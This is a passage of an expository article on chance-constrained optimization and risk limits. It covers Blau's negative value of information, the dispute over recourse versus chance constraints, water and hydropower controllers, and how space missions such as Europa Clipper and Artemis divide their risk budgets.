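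$$P\big(g(x, y(b_1), b_2) \ge 0\big) \ge 1-\Delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad P\big(g(x, y(b_1), b_2) \ge 0 \mid b_1\big) \ge 1-\Delta \ \text{ for every } b_1.$$

The 1972 review by Charnes and colleagues describes models of both kinds. It calls a limit at the start a "total" constraint and a limit after every observation a "conditional" one.

### When free information lowers the value

The value of information is the expected value of the best plan that can use it, minus the expected value of the best plan that cannot. In ordinary decision theory, free information never has a negative value, and perfect information is worth at least as much as any sample. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave a chance-constrained example that breaks both rules. In his example,

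$$0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI},$$

where EVSI is the expected value of sample information and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information.

The lander has the same problem if its limit is 5% instead of 3%. Without radar, a direct descent carries a 4.8% risk, so the lander can always descend directly, for a value of 10. With radar, if the 5% limit applies after each reading, the lander can still descend directly after "firm". After "soft", a direct descent carries a 14.2% risk, so the lander can choose it at most 30.4% of the time. The best plan is then worth 9.28, so the free radar has a value of −0.72.

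A "firm" reading can't help, because the lander was going to descend directly anyway, and a "soft" reading removes an option. By this measure, the operators would do better with the radar off and would give up as much as 0.72 units of value to avoid a reading.

Blau's full ordering appears if the radar is less accurate:

| Radar accuracy | Risk of direct descent after "soft" | Direct descents after "soft" | Value of best plan | Value of information |
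|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radar | – | – | 10 | – |
| 60% | 6.2% | 77% | 9.60 | −0.40 |
| 80% | 10.5% | 42% | 9.26 | −0.74 |
| 90% | 14.2% | 30% | 9.28 | −0.72 |
| 100% | 20% | 21% | 9.37 | −0.63 |

A radar that is right 60% of the time does less damage than a perfect one because it changes the agent's belief only slightly, and the risk of a direct descent stays close to the limit after a "soft" reading.

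Information doesn't always lower the lander's value when the risk limit applies after every reading. At the usual 3% limit, the radar raises the value from 8.1 to 9.12, because a lander without radar is short of risk allowance and a "firm" reading relieves the shortage. The 90% radar lowers the value only if the limit is between about 4% and 14.2%.

The radar also reduces the total crash risk from 4.8% to 2.4%, but the value of information as defined above does not include this reduction. The lander loses 0.72 units of value for 2.4 percentage points less risk, or about 30 units per crash avoided. Operators who would give up more than that to avoid a crash should prefer to have the radar, but then the 5% limit did not describe their preferences well.

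If the 5% limit applies only at the start, the value returns to 10. The lander can ignore the radar and descend directly every time, because the average risk is still 4.8%. More generally, a limit that applies only at the start permits every plan that was available without the information, so having the information can't make the best plan worse.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, treated the negative values of information separately from the reversed order of sample and perfect information. They also complained that Blau went on to make broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics that he only sketched. That may be fair, but the lander example doesn't depend on any position on statistics, because the anomaly follows from applying a fixed risk limit to each updated belief.

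### Paying for shortages instead of limiting them

In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) criticized chance constraints more broadly. They compared them with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can take a corrective action after the uncertainty is resolved and includes the action's cost in the objective. For example, an oil supplier might buy emergency stock from a competitor.

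Suppose the supplier stocks $x$ barrels at a cost of $c$ each, and buys any shortfall at a higher price $q$. If demand is $D$, the recourse problem is

$$\min_x \; c\,x + q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D-x,\,0)\big].$$

One more barrel costs $c$ and saves $q$ whenever demand $D$ exceeds the stock $x$, so the best stock satisfies $P(D > x) = c/q$. If emergency oil costs 20 times as much as ordinary oil, the supplier should run short 5% of the time, as if it had a 5% risk limit.

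The two models give different stock levels when prices change. If ordinary oil doubles in price and emergency oil does not, the optimal chance of a shortage in the recourse model rises from 5% to 10%, but the chance constraint still limits it to 5%. For Gaussian demand with a mean of 100,000 barrels and a standard deviation of 10,000, the optimal stock falls from 116,400 barrels to 112,800 in the recourse model and stays at 116,400 in the chance-constrained model.

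Hogan and colleagues build on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, which they credit to Garstka. They argue that a planner who replaces a recourse model with a chance constraint loses much of the model's practical usefulness. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints carefully enough, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

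Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, answered that the critics' simple example was incorrect. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, replied that this point was tangential and did not affect their own conclusions.

The choice between the two models seems to depend mainly on whether the planner can put a credible price on failure. Recourse is the better model when the planner can correct a shortage at a known cost. It also avoids Blau's dilemma, because the planner minimizes an expected cost and is free to ignore any new information. But Standard Oil's past shortages had required extraordinary measures outside the company's control, which are hard to price, and no corrective action is possible after a lander crashes.

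Chance-constrained programming and two-stage recourse are formally closer than the argument suggests. Charnes and colleagues had already written the two-stage recourse problem as a special case of chance-constrained programming, in which the requirements must hold with probability one and the objective includes the cost of the corrective action.

### A risk limit is not a utility function

The usual proof that free information cannot hurt takes one line. If an agent chooses an action $a$ to maximize expected utility $u$, and may first observe $o$, then

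$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid o] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid o] \;=\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

The left side is the value with the information, and the right side is the value without it. The inequality holds because an agent with the information could still choose the same action after every observation. If the risk limit applies after every observation, however, the agent may choose only among the actions permitted after $o$, and these might not include the action that was best without the information. For example, the lander can't continue the direct descent after a "soft" reading.

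A probability limit also conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility, which says that if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X. Suppose the lander has to choose one descent outright and has already received a "soft" reading. A 5% limit forbids a direct descent, so a slow one is better. Now suppose the reading has not yet arrived, and there is a 74% chance that it will be "firm" and lead to a direct descent. Choosing "direct" for the "soft" case gives a plan worth 10 at 4.8% risk, and choosing "slow" gives one worth 8.96 at 1.38%. Both plans are within the limit, so "direct" is now better. The ranking has reversed because of the "firm" branch, which is the same in both plans.

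*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) credits Wakker with showing how violations of independence can make an agent averse to information. The paper finds a related effect in agents that have a set of plausible probability distributions instead of one and choose the plan with the best worst-case expectation. Free information can hurt such an agent if it has to act on the signal, but not if it may follow a policy that ignores the signal. A risk limit applied at the start allows the lander to follow such a policy, but a limit applied after every reading can rule it out.

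A fixed penalty for each crash, by contrast, avoids Blau's dilemma, though penalties have other drawbacks. An agent that counts the penalty in its payoff maximizes expected utility, so the radar can never make its best plan worse. With a penalty of 120 units per crash, the best plan is worth 4.80 without radar and 7.30 with it.

Later papers disputed whether a utility function could fix chance-constrained programming itself. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who doesn't know a parameter of a probability distribution but can draw a sample before deciding. The paper derives the value of the sample for a recourse model and similar results for chance-constrained models.

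LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that Jagannathan had solved a different problem by introducing a utility function. Information cannot have negative value in the utility problem, but this does not refute Blau, whose example concerned the original problem. LaValle also argued that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments, which would have invalidated Jagannathan's results for chance constraints. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, gave a counterexample to that claim. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

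LaValle's main point looks right however the argument about linearity turns out. A planner can avoid the anomaly by replacing the limit with a utility function, but then it no longer enforces the limit. Using one limit for all possible samples together is a smaller change. It still violates independence, but it lets the planner ignore the sample, so the value of information cannot be negative. However, the planner must accept a 14.2% risk after some readings.

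### Decisions that respond to data

Most plans in operations research cover many periods, with new data in each. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that multistage stochastic programming represents possible futures as a tree of scenarios and lets each decision depend on the scenario. Decisions must be the same in scenarios that cannot yet be told apart. This rule, called non-anticipativity, is also why a driving plan has shared first moves. The main practical obstacle is that the number of scenarios grows rapidly with the number of stages.

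Guigues and Henrion (2016), in *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules*, explain chance constraints with a two-stage reservoir problem. The operator chooses a first release of water, observes the first inflow, and then chooses a second release before knowing the second inflow. A static chance constraint fixes both releases in advance, while a dynamic one lets the second release depend on the first inflow.

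Suppose two independent inflows each change the water level by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, and the final level may exceed a flood limit with at most 5% probability. With fixed releases, the two random changes combine to a standard deviation of 14.1 centimeters, so the operator must aim 23.3 centimeters below the limit. If the second release instead removes whatever extra water arrived in the first stage, only the second random change remains and the margin falls to 16.4 centimeters. The reservoir can then hold more water under the same risk limit.

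This is a linear decision rule, in which each decision is a linear function of past observations. Reservoir planners have used such rules with chance constraints since 1969. After a very large first inflow, the rule could set a release greater than the turbines can handle, so Guigues and Henrion project it onto the physical limits, which in this case means releasing as much as the turbines allow. Linear rules are a compromise. The best rules in an earlier reservoir study were clearly not linear, but the more flexible kind of rule used there was practical to compute for only three or four stages.

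Guigues and Henrion also restrict the risk limit, a chance constraint, to the flood reserve, where a violation is possible but has no obvious price. The turbine limits must hold with certainty. If the water level falls too low for a release, the model subtracts the lost sales from profit. This seems a sensible answer to Hogan and colleagues, because it uses a risk limit only where there is no price to use instead.

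The limit has to cover all periods jointly. Guigues and Henrion cite a reservoir plan that had a 90% chance of meeting its level requirements in each period but only a 32% chance of meeting them in every period, about the same as for 11 independent periods.

*A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming* (2026) studies how to control three connected lakes under separate limits on the probabilities of flood and drought. The rainfall is not Gaussian, so the usual margin formula is inaccurate, and methods based on random sampling need very many samples. The paper's method instead computes the chance constraint from the known parameters of the rainfall distribution.

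### Equal shares and adaptive plans in Barcelona's water network

Drinking water networks are a useful test of whether planning for later adaptation is worthwhile. Operators pump water into tanks when electricity is cheap, without knowing exactly how much people will use. In *On the Assessment of Tree-Based and Chance-Constrained Predictive Control Approaches*, Grosso, Maestre and colleagues compared two controllers on a small part of Barcelona's network, with three tanks and four areas of demand.

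One controller uses the union bound to split the risk limit equally among the requirements and plans a single sequence of pump settings. The other plans over a tree of demand scenarios, with settings that branch as demand becomes known. Both look 24 hours ahead and replan every hour. The tree accounts for the risk limit through the number of scenarios it starts with, 59 for a 10% limit and 599 for a 1% limit, rather than through explicit risk shares. An algorithm then merges similar scenarios to make the tree smaller.

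The table gives the average daily cost over eight simulated days for the smallest tree tested at each limit. This cost combines water and pumping costs with penalties for low stocks and abrupt changes in flow.

| Risk limit | Equal split: cost | Tree: cost | Tree: hours with a shortage | Tree: time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58,536 | 58,397 | 0 | 0.9 s |
| 20% | 58,541 | 58,482 | 3 | 1.2 s |
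| 10% | 58,558 | 58,610 | 0 | 2.6 s |
| 1% | 58,612 | out of memory | – | – |
| 0.1% | 58,668 | out of memory | – | – |

The equal split never caused a shortage and took about 1.25 seconds per plan at every limit. The tree was 0.2% cheaper at the 30% limit and 0.1% more expensive at the 10% limit. These differences are too small to mean much in a single eight-day simulation. Larger trees were not reliably better. At the 10% limit, a tree with 44 scenarios took 13.5 seconds per plan and had a shortage during one hour.

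The benefit of planning for adaptation is probably small here because the equal-split controller also adapts. Its plan assumes a fixed sequence of settings, but the controller replans an hour later using the latest tank levels. A slightly low tank can be refilled, so failing to anticipate the correction does little harm. The lander cannot recover in this way, so a plan that ignores the radar reading does much more harm.

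Grosso, Ocampo-Martínez and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Drinking Water Networks*, applied the equal split to the full network, with 63 tanks and 114 pumps and valves. They chose equal shares because optimizing them would add many decision variables. The upper and lower limits of 63 tanks over 24 hours alone require 3,024 shares.

In a four-day simulation, a controller that ignored forecast errors had an average cost of 2,297 but let some tanks fall below the volume needed to meet demand. With a 50% risk limit, the cost rose by 8% to 2,486 and the shortages disappeared. Tightening the limit from 50% to 1% raised the cost by only another 0.9%, to 2,510.

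The margin formula shows why the limit matters so little. With 3,024 equal shares, a 50% limit requires a margin of 3.59 standard deviations for each tank limit, and a 1% limit requires 4.51. Cutting the allowed risk by a factor of 50 therefore widens the margins by only about a quarter. The formula also shows that the nominal 50% limit was already very cautious, so an operator should not read it as an actual failure rate.

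### Moving risk between dams

Adapting the shares can help when conditions differ across a system. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* tests this on a model of four dams on the Lower Columbia River over a full year, using a controller that replans every hour. Besides the equal split, the controller has a version that enforces the joint limit on all the reservoirs directly, so a reservoir near its boundary can use risk that the others don't need.

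The adaptive method met the reliability target in more hours than the equal split at every limit tested. Cohn and colleagues, who developed the method, prove that its shares become equal when the river is steady and the reservoirs face the same conditions. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable default in calm periods, and the adaptive method should help most during floods and droughts. It is slower, and its computing time grows faster with the number of dams, but a plan for twelve dams took only 1.89 seconds.

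A better model of the uncertainty also reduced shortfalls substantially. When an upstream dam releases more water, the flow into the next reservoir becomes harder to predict. Cohn and colleagues compared several controllers designed for 95% reliability. They measured shortfall as the total volume by which reservoirs fell below a lower reference level. Three controllers that assumed a constant forecast error had shortfalls of 1,771 to 1,922 million cubic meters over the year, although they handled the uncertainty in different ways. A chance-constrained controller that let the error grow with upstream releases had a shortfall of 1,365 million. It used the same equal split as the chance-constrained controller with constant errors.

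The limit in these tests resets every hour with the latest forecast, so Blau's dilemma can arise under it. The better error model still raised generation slightly, by 8.4 gigawatt-hours over the year. It made the controller more cautious about releasing water, which kept the reservoirs fuller, and the same water generates more power when it falls from a greater height.

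## How space missions divide their risk limits

The hydropower controller on the Columbia River can move risk between dams every hour. Space agencies usually set a risk limit years before launch, and their engineers show before the flight that the design stays within it. They also divide the limit among mission phases or the ways a spacecraft might fail, but they do most of this on the ground.

### Keeping Earth's microbes out of Europa's ocean

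Jupiter's moon Europa probably has a saltwater ocean under its ice. NASA's Europa Clipper, which left Earth in October 2024, should reach Jupiter in 2030 and fly past Europa more than 40 times, often at an altitude of about 25 kilometers. If it crashed, microbes from Earth could reach the water and confuse any later search for life. NASA therefore requires the probability that even one living microbe contaminates an ocean or other body of liquid water to be below 1 in 10,000 for the whole mission.

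Mission planners long estimated this probability with the Coleman–Sagan formula, which starts with the number of microbes on the spacecraft and multiplies it by the fraction that get through each stage of the trip. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined a version from 2000 in a critical 2012 report:

$$N_s = N_0\,F_1 F_2 F_3 F_4 F_5 F_6 F_7.$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of living cells measured before launch, and the factors are:

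- $F_1$: total cells for each cell that grows in a laboratory culture
- $F_2$: the fraction left after cleaning and sterilization
- $F_3$: the fraction that survive the cruise
- $F_4$: the fraction that survive the radiation near Europa
- $F_5$: the probability of landing where the ice is active
- $F_6$: the fraction that end up buried
- $F_7$: the probability that a microbe survives and multiplies

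The 2000 calculation did this for four classes of microbes with different resistance to radiation and added the results. The total was 0.38 in 10,000, within the limit.

The National Academies objected that most of these factors depend on one another. The microbes that survive the vacuum and radiation of the cruise are largely the ones best able to survive radiation at Europa. Suppose 1% of microbes survive the cruise, and 1% of a fresh sample would survive Europa. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but if the same 1% survive both, the true figure is 1 in 100.

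The factors are also poorly known. NASA's standard test counts only heat-resistant spores that grow in the laboratory, and biologists have cultured fewer than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organisms in nature. An error of three or four orders of magnitude in the number of microbes changes the result by the same factor. With a thousandfold uncertainty in either direction, the true value behind an estimate of 0.38 in 10,000 could be anywhere from about 4 in 100 million to 4 in 100.

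A third problem is that all the microbes arrive on the same spacecraft. If it lands somewhere active, most of the survivors may reach water; otherwise, none will. Suppose the soft ground in the lander example is wet, and landing there puts every surviving microbe into the water. The probability of soft ground is still 20%, and each microbe has an independent 1% chance of surviving the trip.

| Microbes at launch | Average number reaching water | Probability that at least one does |
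|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 12.7% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.9% |

The Coleman–Sagan formula gives the average in the middle column. Treating that average as a probability applies the union bound to the microbes, which overstates the risk for the same reason it does with ten requirements that always fail together. Dependence among the survival factors can make the formula's answer too low, while the shared landing makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

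The National Academies recommended replacing the multiplication with seven yes-or-no questions, each about a single factor, such as whether the destination is habitable or whether anything could carry microbes below the surface. A reassuring answer to any of the first six would exempt a mission from rigorous sterilization. If only the seventh answer were reassuring, the mission would need moderate heating of its sealed components. If no answer were reassuring, the mission would have to be stringently sterilized or cancelled.

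This stops errors from compounding, but partial protection earns no credit in a list of yes-or-no questions. A risk planner could combine two independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 to just reach a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even though neither barrier is convincing by itself.

### Europa Clipper's chain of events

NASA kept its probability limit, so the Clipper team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) still had to estimate a probability. The team linked three models, covering impact, resurfacing of the ice, and biology. It combined them for each maneuver in the flight plan and added up the results. In simplified form,

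$$P_C = \sum_m P(F_m)\;P(I \mid F_m)\;P(W \mid I, F_m)\;P(S \mid W, I, F_m).$$

$F_m$ means that the spacecraft fails permanently after maneuver $m$, and $I$ means that it then hits an icy moon. $W$ means that debris lands where resurfacing brings it into contact with water, and $S$ means that at least one microbe is still alive. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events in the chain, which addresses the objection about independence. The calculation also counts a contaminated ocean once, however many microbes arrive.

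Nobody can know before launch which maneuver, if any, will be the spacecraft's last. The possible failures are hidden cases, and the limit applies to the sum of their contamination risks, each weighted by the probability of that failure. These weighted risks add exactly because the spacecraft can fail for good only once. The team did not have to give each failure its own share, so one bad case can use most of the limit. If the only danger were a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing after one particular maneuver, the limit would allow almost a 1 in 10 chance of contamination once that crash had happened. The lander's 11% risk on soft ground comes from the same kind of averaging. Applying the limit again after a crash would be useless because nobody could act on it.

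The first estimate was 1.5 in 10,000, which is 50% above the limit. A different trajectory would have reduced the chance of an impact, but only with drastic changes to the mission and its science. In the resurfacing model, the result depended most on how long the ocean has to stay clean. The team used 1,000 years because 100 seemed too short for missions that take decades and nothing clearly justified 10,000. If resurfacing happens at a steady rate, the same spacecraft would have a risk of about 0.15 in 10,000 over 100 years, which is within the limit, and about 15 in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

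Cleaning the spacecraft made almost no difference to the estimate, for the reason shown in the lander table. Clipper has about 7,500 square meters of surface, and most hardware was allowed up to 300 spores per square meter. The team assumed 60,000 living microbes for every spore detected, which gives roughly 135 billion microbes. Newer data suggest a ratio closer to 1,200, but that still leaves 2.7 billion. The team found that the number of microbes would have to fall by more than 11 orders of magnitude before the estimate changed, and by 13 to meet the risk limit through sterilization alone.

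Most flight electronics and optics could not withstand that much sterilization. Damaged parts would also make the spacecraft more likely to fail and crash, so sterilization would lower the last factor in the chain but raise the first. The titanium vault that shields the electronics from Jupiter's radiation also shields microbes. The project therefore argued that a crash followed by contact with water was unlikely, instead of trying to show that the debris would be sterile.

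At a workshop in November 2018, outside experts accepted the model but judged several of its assumptions too cautious. The team then changed three inputs: how the model spreads impact debris over the surface, the angle at which a grazing spacecraft ricochets, and the radiation dose at which hardware counts as sterile. Those changes brought the estimate below 1 in 10,000, and JPL and NASA headquarters signed an agreement accepting the result.

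The new sterilization dose was 2.5 megarads, a common value in the biomedical industry. JPL engineers had reviewed 130 survival curves covering 70 species and found that most ordinary cells die at doses between 1 and 3 megarads. They could not extrapolate reliably for the toughest organisms, such as *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which are the most likely to survive the trip.

Clipper's model is clearly better than the old formula. Its result depends mainly on impact and geology, and the National Academies had identified the chance of hitting an active area as the factor scientists could estimate best. However, data on Europa's resurfacing are limited, and the first estimate exceeded the limit by a factor of only 1.5, so a later estimate slightly below it is weak evidence that the true risk is under 1 in 10,000. The model's deliberate caution is stronger evidence. For example, it counts any resurfacing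 as contact with water below the ice.

### Dividing the risk of losing a crew

NASA limits the probability of losing the astronauts on a crewed flight. For the first two Artemis Moon landings, the thresholds are 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown. NASA's inspector general reported these figures in March 2026, and Spaceflight Now covered them in *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. The risk was about 1 in 10 for Apollo crews and about 1 in 70 for space shuttle crews.

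If a crew has to survive lunar operations and everything else, the survival probabilities multiply. The risk $x$ left for all the other phases satisfies

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40}\right)(1-x) = 1-\tfrac{1}{30}, \qquad x = \tfrac{1}{117}.$$

Subtraction gives 1 in 120, so the union bound would waste very little here. The 1 in 117 is inferred from the two thresholds. NASA's own limits for launch, the journey and reentry could add up to less, with the rest held in reserve.

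NASA's requirements for commercial flights to the International Space Station, quoted in 1517's *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk*, set risk limits by phase. The table combines the two programs, with the inferred figures marked.

| Mission | Phase | Risk of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis landing | Lunar operations | 1 in 40 |
| | Everything else | 1 in 117 (inferred) |
| | Whole mission | 1 in 30 |
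| 210-day station mission | Ascent | 1 in 1,000 |
| | Entry | 1 in 1,000 |
| | Everything else | 1 in 585 (inferred) |
| | Whole mission | 1 in 270 |

Both divisions are unequal. Lunar operations get about three quarters of the Artemis risk, and the months between ascent and entry get almost half of the risk of a station mission. A planner would set the shares by comparing how much a little more risk would gain in each phase. An agency also has reason to fix the shares early, because different companies build the rocket, the capsule and the lander, and each needs a risk limit to design to.

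Fixed shares leave some of the allowed risk unused if one team does better than required. If the lunar phase turned out to carry a risk of 1 in 60, the overall limit would allow 1 in 59 for everything else, about twice the original share. A program could use the extra allowance for a simpler capsule or a cheaper test campaign, but only if it learned about the improvement early enough to change the design.

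Engineers don't know the true risk of a new vehicle, so the station requirements limit the mean of a probability distribution over that risk. Suppose a design has a 90% chance of being sound, with a 1 in 10,000 risk on ascent, and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw that raises the risk to 1 in 110. The mean is 1 in 1,000, so the vehicle meets its limit. This is again an average over hidden cases. Every vehicle of that design would share the flaw, so their risks are linked, like those of the 1,000 landers sent to one plain.

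Crewed spacecraft also have plans that depend on observations. The Space Launch System, the rocket for Artemis crews, has abort triggers, which detect a dangerous failure and recommend that the capsule escape. If failure $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the crew survives it with probability $a_i$, then

$$P(\text{loss of crew}) = \sum_i p_i\,(1-a_i).$$

A rocket that fails once in 100 launches would meet a 1 in 1,000 limit on the chance of losing the crew if 90% of aborts succeeded. NASA judges each abort trigger by how much it reduces that chance. In the planners' terms, each trigger adds an observation branch, and engineers count the risk of that branch before launch.

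Judging whether a mission meets its threshold also requires evidence about the hardware. In *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the NASA Office of Inspector General found gaps in how NASA tests the lunar landers and analyzes crew survival. NASA would also have no way to rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon.

*NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the uncrewed test landings do not have to include life support, airlocks or the elevator on SpaceX's lander. NASA also does not require either company to demonstrate the full return from the surface to docking. NASA officials defended leaving out life support as a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule.

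The clearest example of what such a test could reveal is whether the elevator works on tilted ground. The elevator is currently the crew's only way back into the cabin, which is about 115 feet up. Spaceflight Now notes that slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, while NASA's requirement for tilt tolerance is 8 degrees. An uncrewed landing with an elevator would test it on such ground before anyone's life depends on it. Without that test, some of the evidence for the 1 in 40 figure has to come from analysis and tests on Earth.

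NASA will wait to choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until testing shows which is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. This is like setting a later branching time, since the program pays to develop both landers until it has an observation that tells them apart.

### Shaping the spread of a trajectory

Trajectory designers come closest to the planners' methods. Covariance steering chooses a planned path together with the feedback that will correct deviations from it, so that the designer controls both the average position and the spread around it. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use controls of the form

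$$u_k = v_k + K_k\,y_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the planned control at step $k$, $y_k$ is the deviation that past disturbances would have caused without feedback, and $K_k$ sets how strongly the spacecraft responds. The planned controls move the average and the gains $K_k$ change the spread.

Suppose the lander gets a position fix shortly before the ridge. Its drift from the path by then has a standard deviation of 8 meters, and later disturbances will add drift with a standard deviation of 6 meters. Without a correction, the total spread is $\sqrt{8^2+6^2} = 10$ meters, as in the earlier example. The ridge still has a 0.91% share of the risk, and the thrusters can shift the lander by at most 12 meters.

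| Drift removed | Spread at the ridge | Margin needed | Chance the correction exceeds 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 m | 23.6 m | 0% |
| 50% | 7.2 m | 17.0 m | 0.27% |
| 75% | 6.3 m | 14.9 m | 4.6% |
| 100% | 6.0 m | 14.2 m | 13.4% |

Removing half of the drift brings most of the benefit. Stronger feedback shrinks the margin only slightly more, because it can't remove disturbances that haven't happened yet. It also often requires more thrust than the thrusters can deliver.

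Earlier work on covariance steering gave every requirement at every time step the same share of risk. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras were the first to optimize the shares as well. Their method finds the best planned controls and gains for fixed shares, which is a convex problem, then adjusts the shares using Iterative Risk Allocation. It repeats both steps until the objective value stops falling.

Their example is a spacecraft approaching another to dock. It has limited thrust and must stay inside a line-of-sight region throughout. They handle flat-sided regions and true cones, for which the simple margin formula does not work. The optimized plans tend to let the final spread grow as large as the requirements allow, which makes them less conservative than plans that divide the risk equally. But Barbosa and Löfberg's warning that alternating methods may miss the best combination applies here too.

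### A low-thrust flight to Ceres

*Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (Oguri and Lantoine, 2026) applies covariance steering to a whole interplanetary flight. The simulated spacecraft leaves Earth in December 2030, swings past Mars in August 2031 and reaches the dwarf planet Ceres four years later. Its weak engine runs for long periods, often leaving little spare thrust for corrections.

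The model includes errors in the launch, in navigation and in the engine's thrust, as well as small unmodeled forces. Tracking updates arrive about every 45 days. The spacecraft corrects its course using an estimate of its position, so its actual spread has two parts:

$$P_k = \hat{P}_k + \tilde{P}_k.$$

$\hat{P}_k$ measures how far the estimated position strays from the plan, and $\tilde{P}_k$ measures the error in that estimate. Feedback can reduce only $\hat{P}_k$.

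In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the size of the estimation error doesn't depend on the measured values, so the method can compute it in advance. One set of gains can therefore replace a separate plan for every possible reading. The lander's radar is harder to plan for because a "soft" reading leaves the agent much less certain about the ground than a "firm" one.

Each risk limit is 0.1%, both for the thrust needed in each period and for flying too low past Mars. Oguri and Lantoine fix these values and do not optimize the split. For thrust, the requirement is

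$$\|\bar{u}_k\| + 4.03\,\sigma_k \le u_{\max},$$

where $\bar{u}_k$ is the planned thrust acceleration and $\sigma_k$ is the largest standard deviation of the corrections in any direction. The multiplier is larger than the 3.09 for a single boundary because a correction can point anywhere in three dimensions. An older bound used 5.45. If $\sigma_k$ were 5% of the maximum, the new multiplier would let the designer plan for 80% of full thrust, compared with 73% under the old one.

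The objective is to minimize an upper bound on ΔV99, the total velocity change that is enough in 99% of cases. Velocity change is the usual measure of how much propellant a trajectory needs.

| Trajectory | Planned altitude at Mars | Planned velocity change | ΔV99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 300 km | 6.74 km/s | – |
| Includes risk limits | 417 km | 6.81 km/s | 7.09 km/s |

The first trajectory passes Mars at exactly the minimum altitude, so even a small error could take it too low. Moving the planned path 117 kilometers higher raises the planned velocity change by only 1%. The reserve for corrections adds more, bringing the total to 5% above what the first trajectory needs. The optimizer also reduced the planned thrust just before Mars and just before Ceres, leaving room for corrections. Mission designers often insert such margins by hand, as periods when the engine must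 stay off.

In 100 simulated flights, the spacecraft stayed within its thrust limit and above the minimum altitude at Mars. This supports the linear approximations but can't confirm a risk as low as 0.1%, because a trajectory with a 2% chance of failure would pass all 100 simulations about 13% of the time. Some flights ended outside the required-accuracy ellipse at Ceres because the dynamics are nonlinear.

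The flight has about 40 thrust periods, so the union bound guarantees only that the total risk is at most about 4%. Most of that risk is of failures much less serious than hitting Mars, since a spacecraft that needs slightly more thrust than it has can often finish the correction later. Optimizing how the risk is divided would probably save propellant, but a designer would first have to decide whether a missed correction and a lost spacecraft should count toward the same risk limit.

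### What can change after launch

These limits apply only at the start. Suppose the lander uses the feedback that removes half of its drift, and the fix shows that it is 16 meters too close to the ridge. After the planned correction, it will pass the ridge with 9 meters to spare and a 6.6% risk of hitting it. The plan allowed for this because a drift that large toward the ridge happens only 2.3% of the time. If the computer applied a new 0.91% limit after the fix, it would find no permitted plan, because even the full 12-meter correction leaves a 1.5% risk.

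Mission teams do respond to what they learn. 1517 recounts that Apollo 8 controllers canceled two planned course corrections because the trajectory was already accurate enough. Oguri and Lantoine explain that for low-thrust missions, ground teams typically compute a new trajectory from the spacecraft's current position at regular intervals, and JPL has software called Veil for this. Computing a new trajectory need not change the risk limit. A team that reapplied the original limits each time would create the mismatch between planning and replanning described earlier.

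Neither the Clipper assessment nor the low-thrust method moves part of its limit from one phase to another after launch, and the Artemis thresholds are fixed numbers for a phase and for the whole mission. It is unclear whether any mission has formally reassigned its risk limit in flight, but the planners offer a way to do it. For example, Ono and colleagues' Mars-landing policy chooses each correction based on the position the spacecraft has reached, and its designers count all those choices against one limit beforehand.

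Setting a new risk limit during Europa Clipper's flight would defeat the purpose of the original one. Suppose the team spreads the original 1 in 10,000 evenly over the flybys. If it applied a new 1 in 10,000 limit halfway through and planned riskier flybys to use it, the total risk would rise to 1.5 in 10,000. The risk taken in the first half would still count toward the limit the team promised before launch, even though nothing had gone wrong.

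Suppose a crew is in lunar orbit, and conditions at the landing site are good 90% of the time, with a 1.5% risk for the rest of lunar operations, and bad 10% of the time, with an 11.5% risk. The average risk is 2.5%, or 1 in 40, so a plan to land in all conditions would meet the threshold. But astronauts who could see that conditions were bad would face odds of about 1 in 9. A limit applied after every observation would rule out landing in those conditions. To give the crew that protection, the program would have to write it into the flight rules before launch.

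## When the probabilities are wrong

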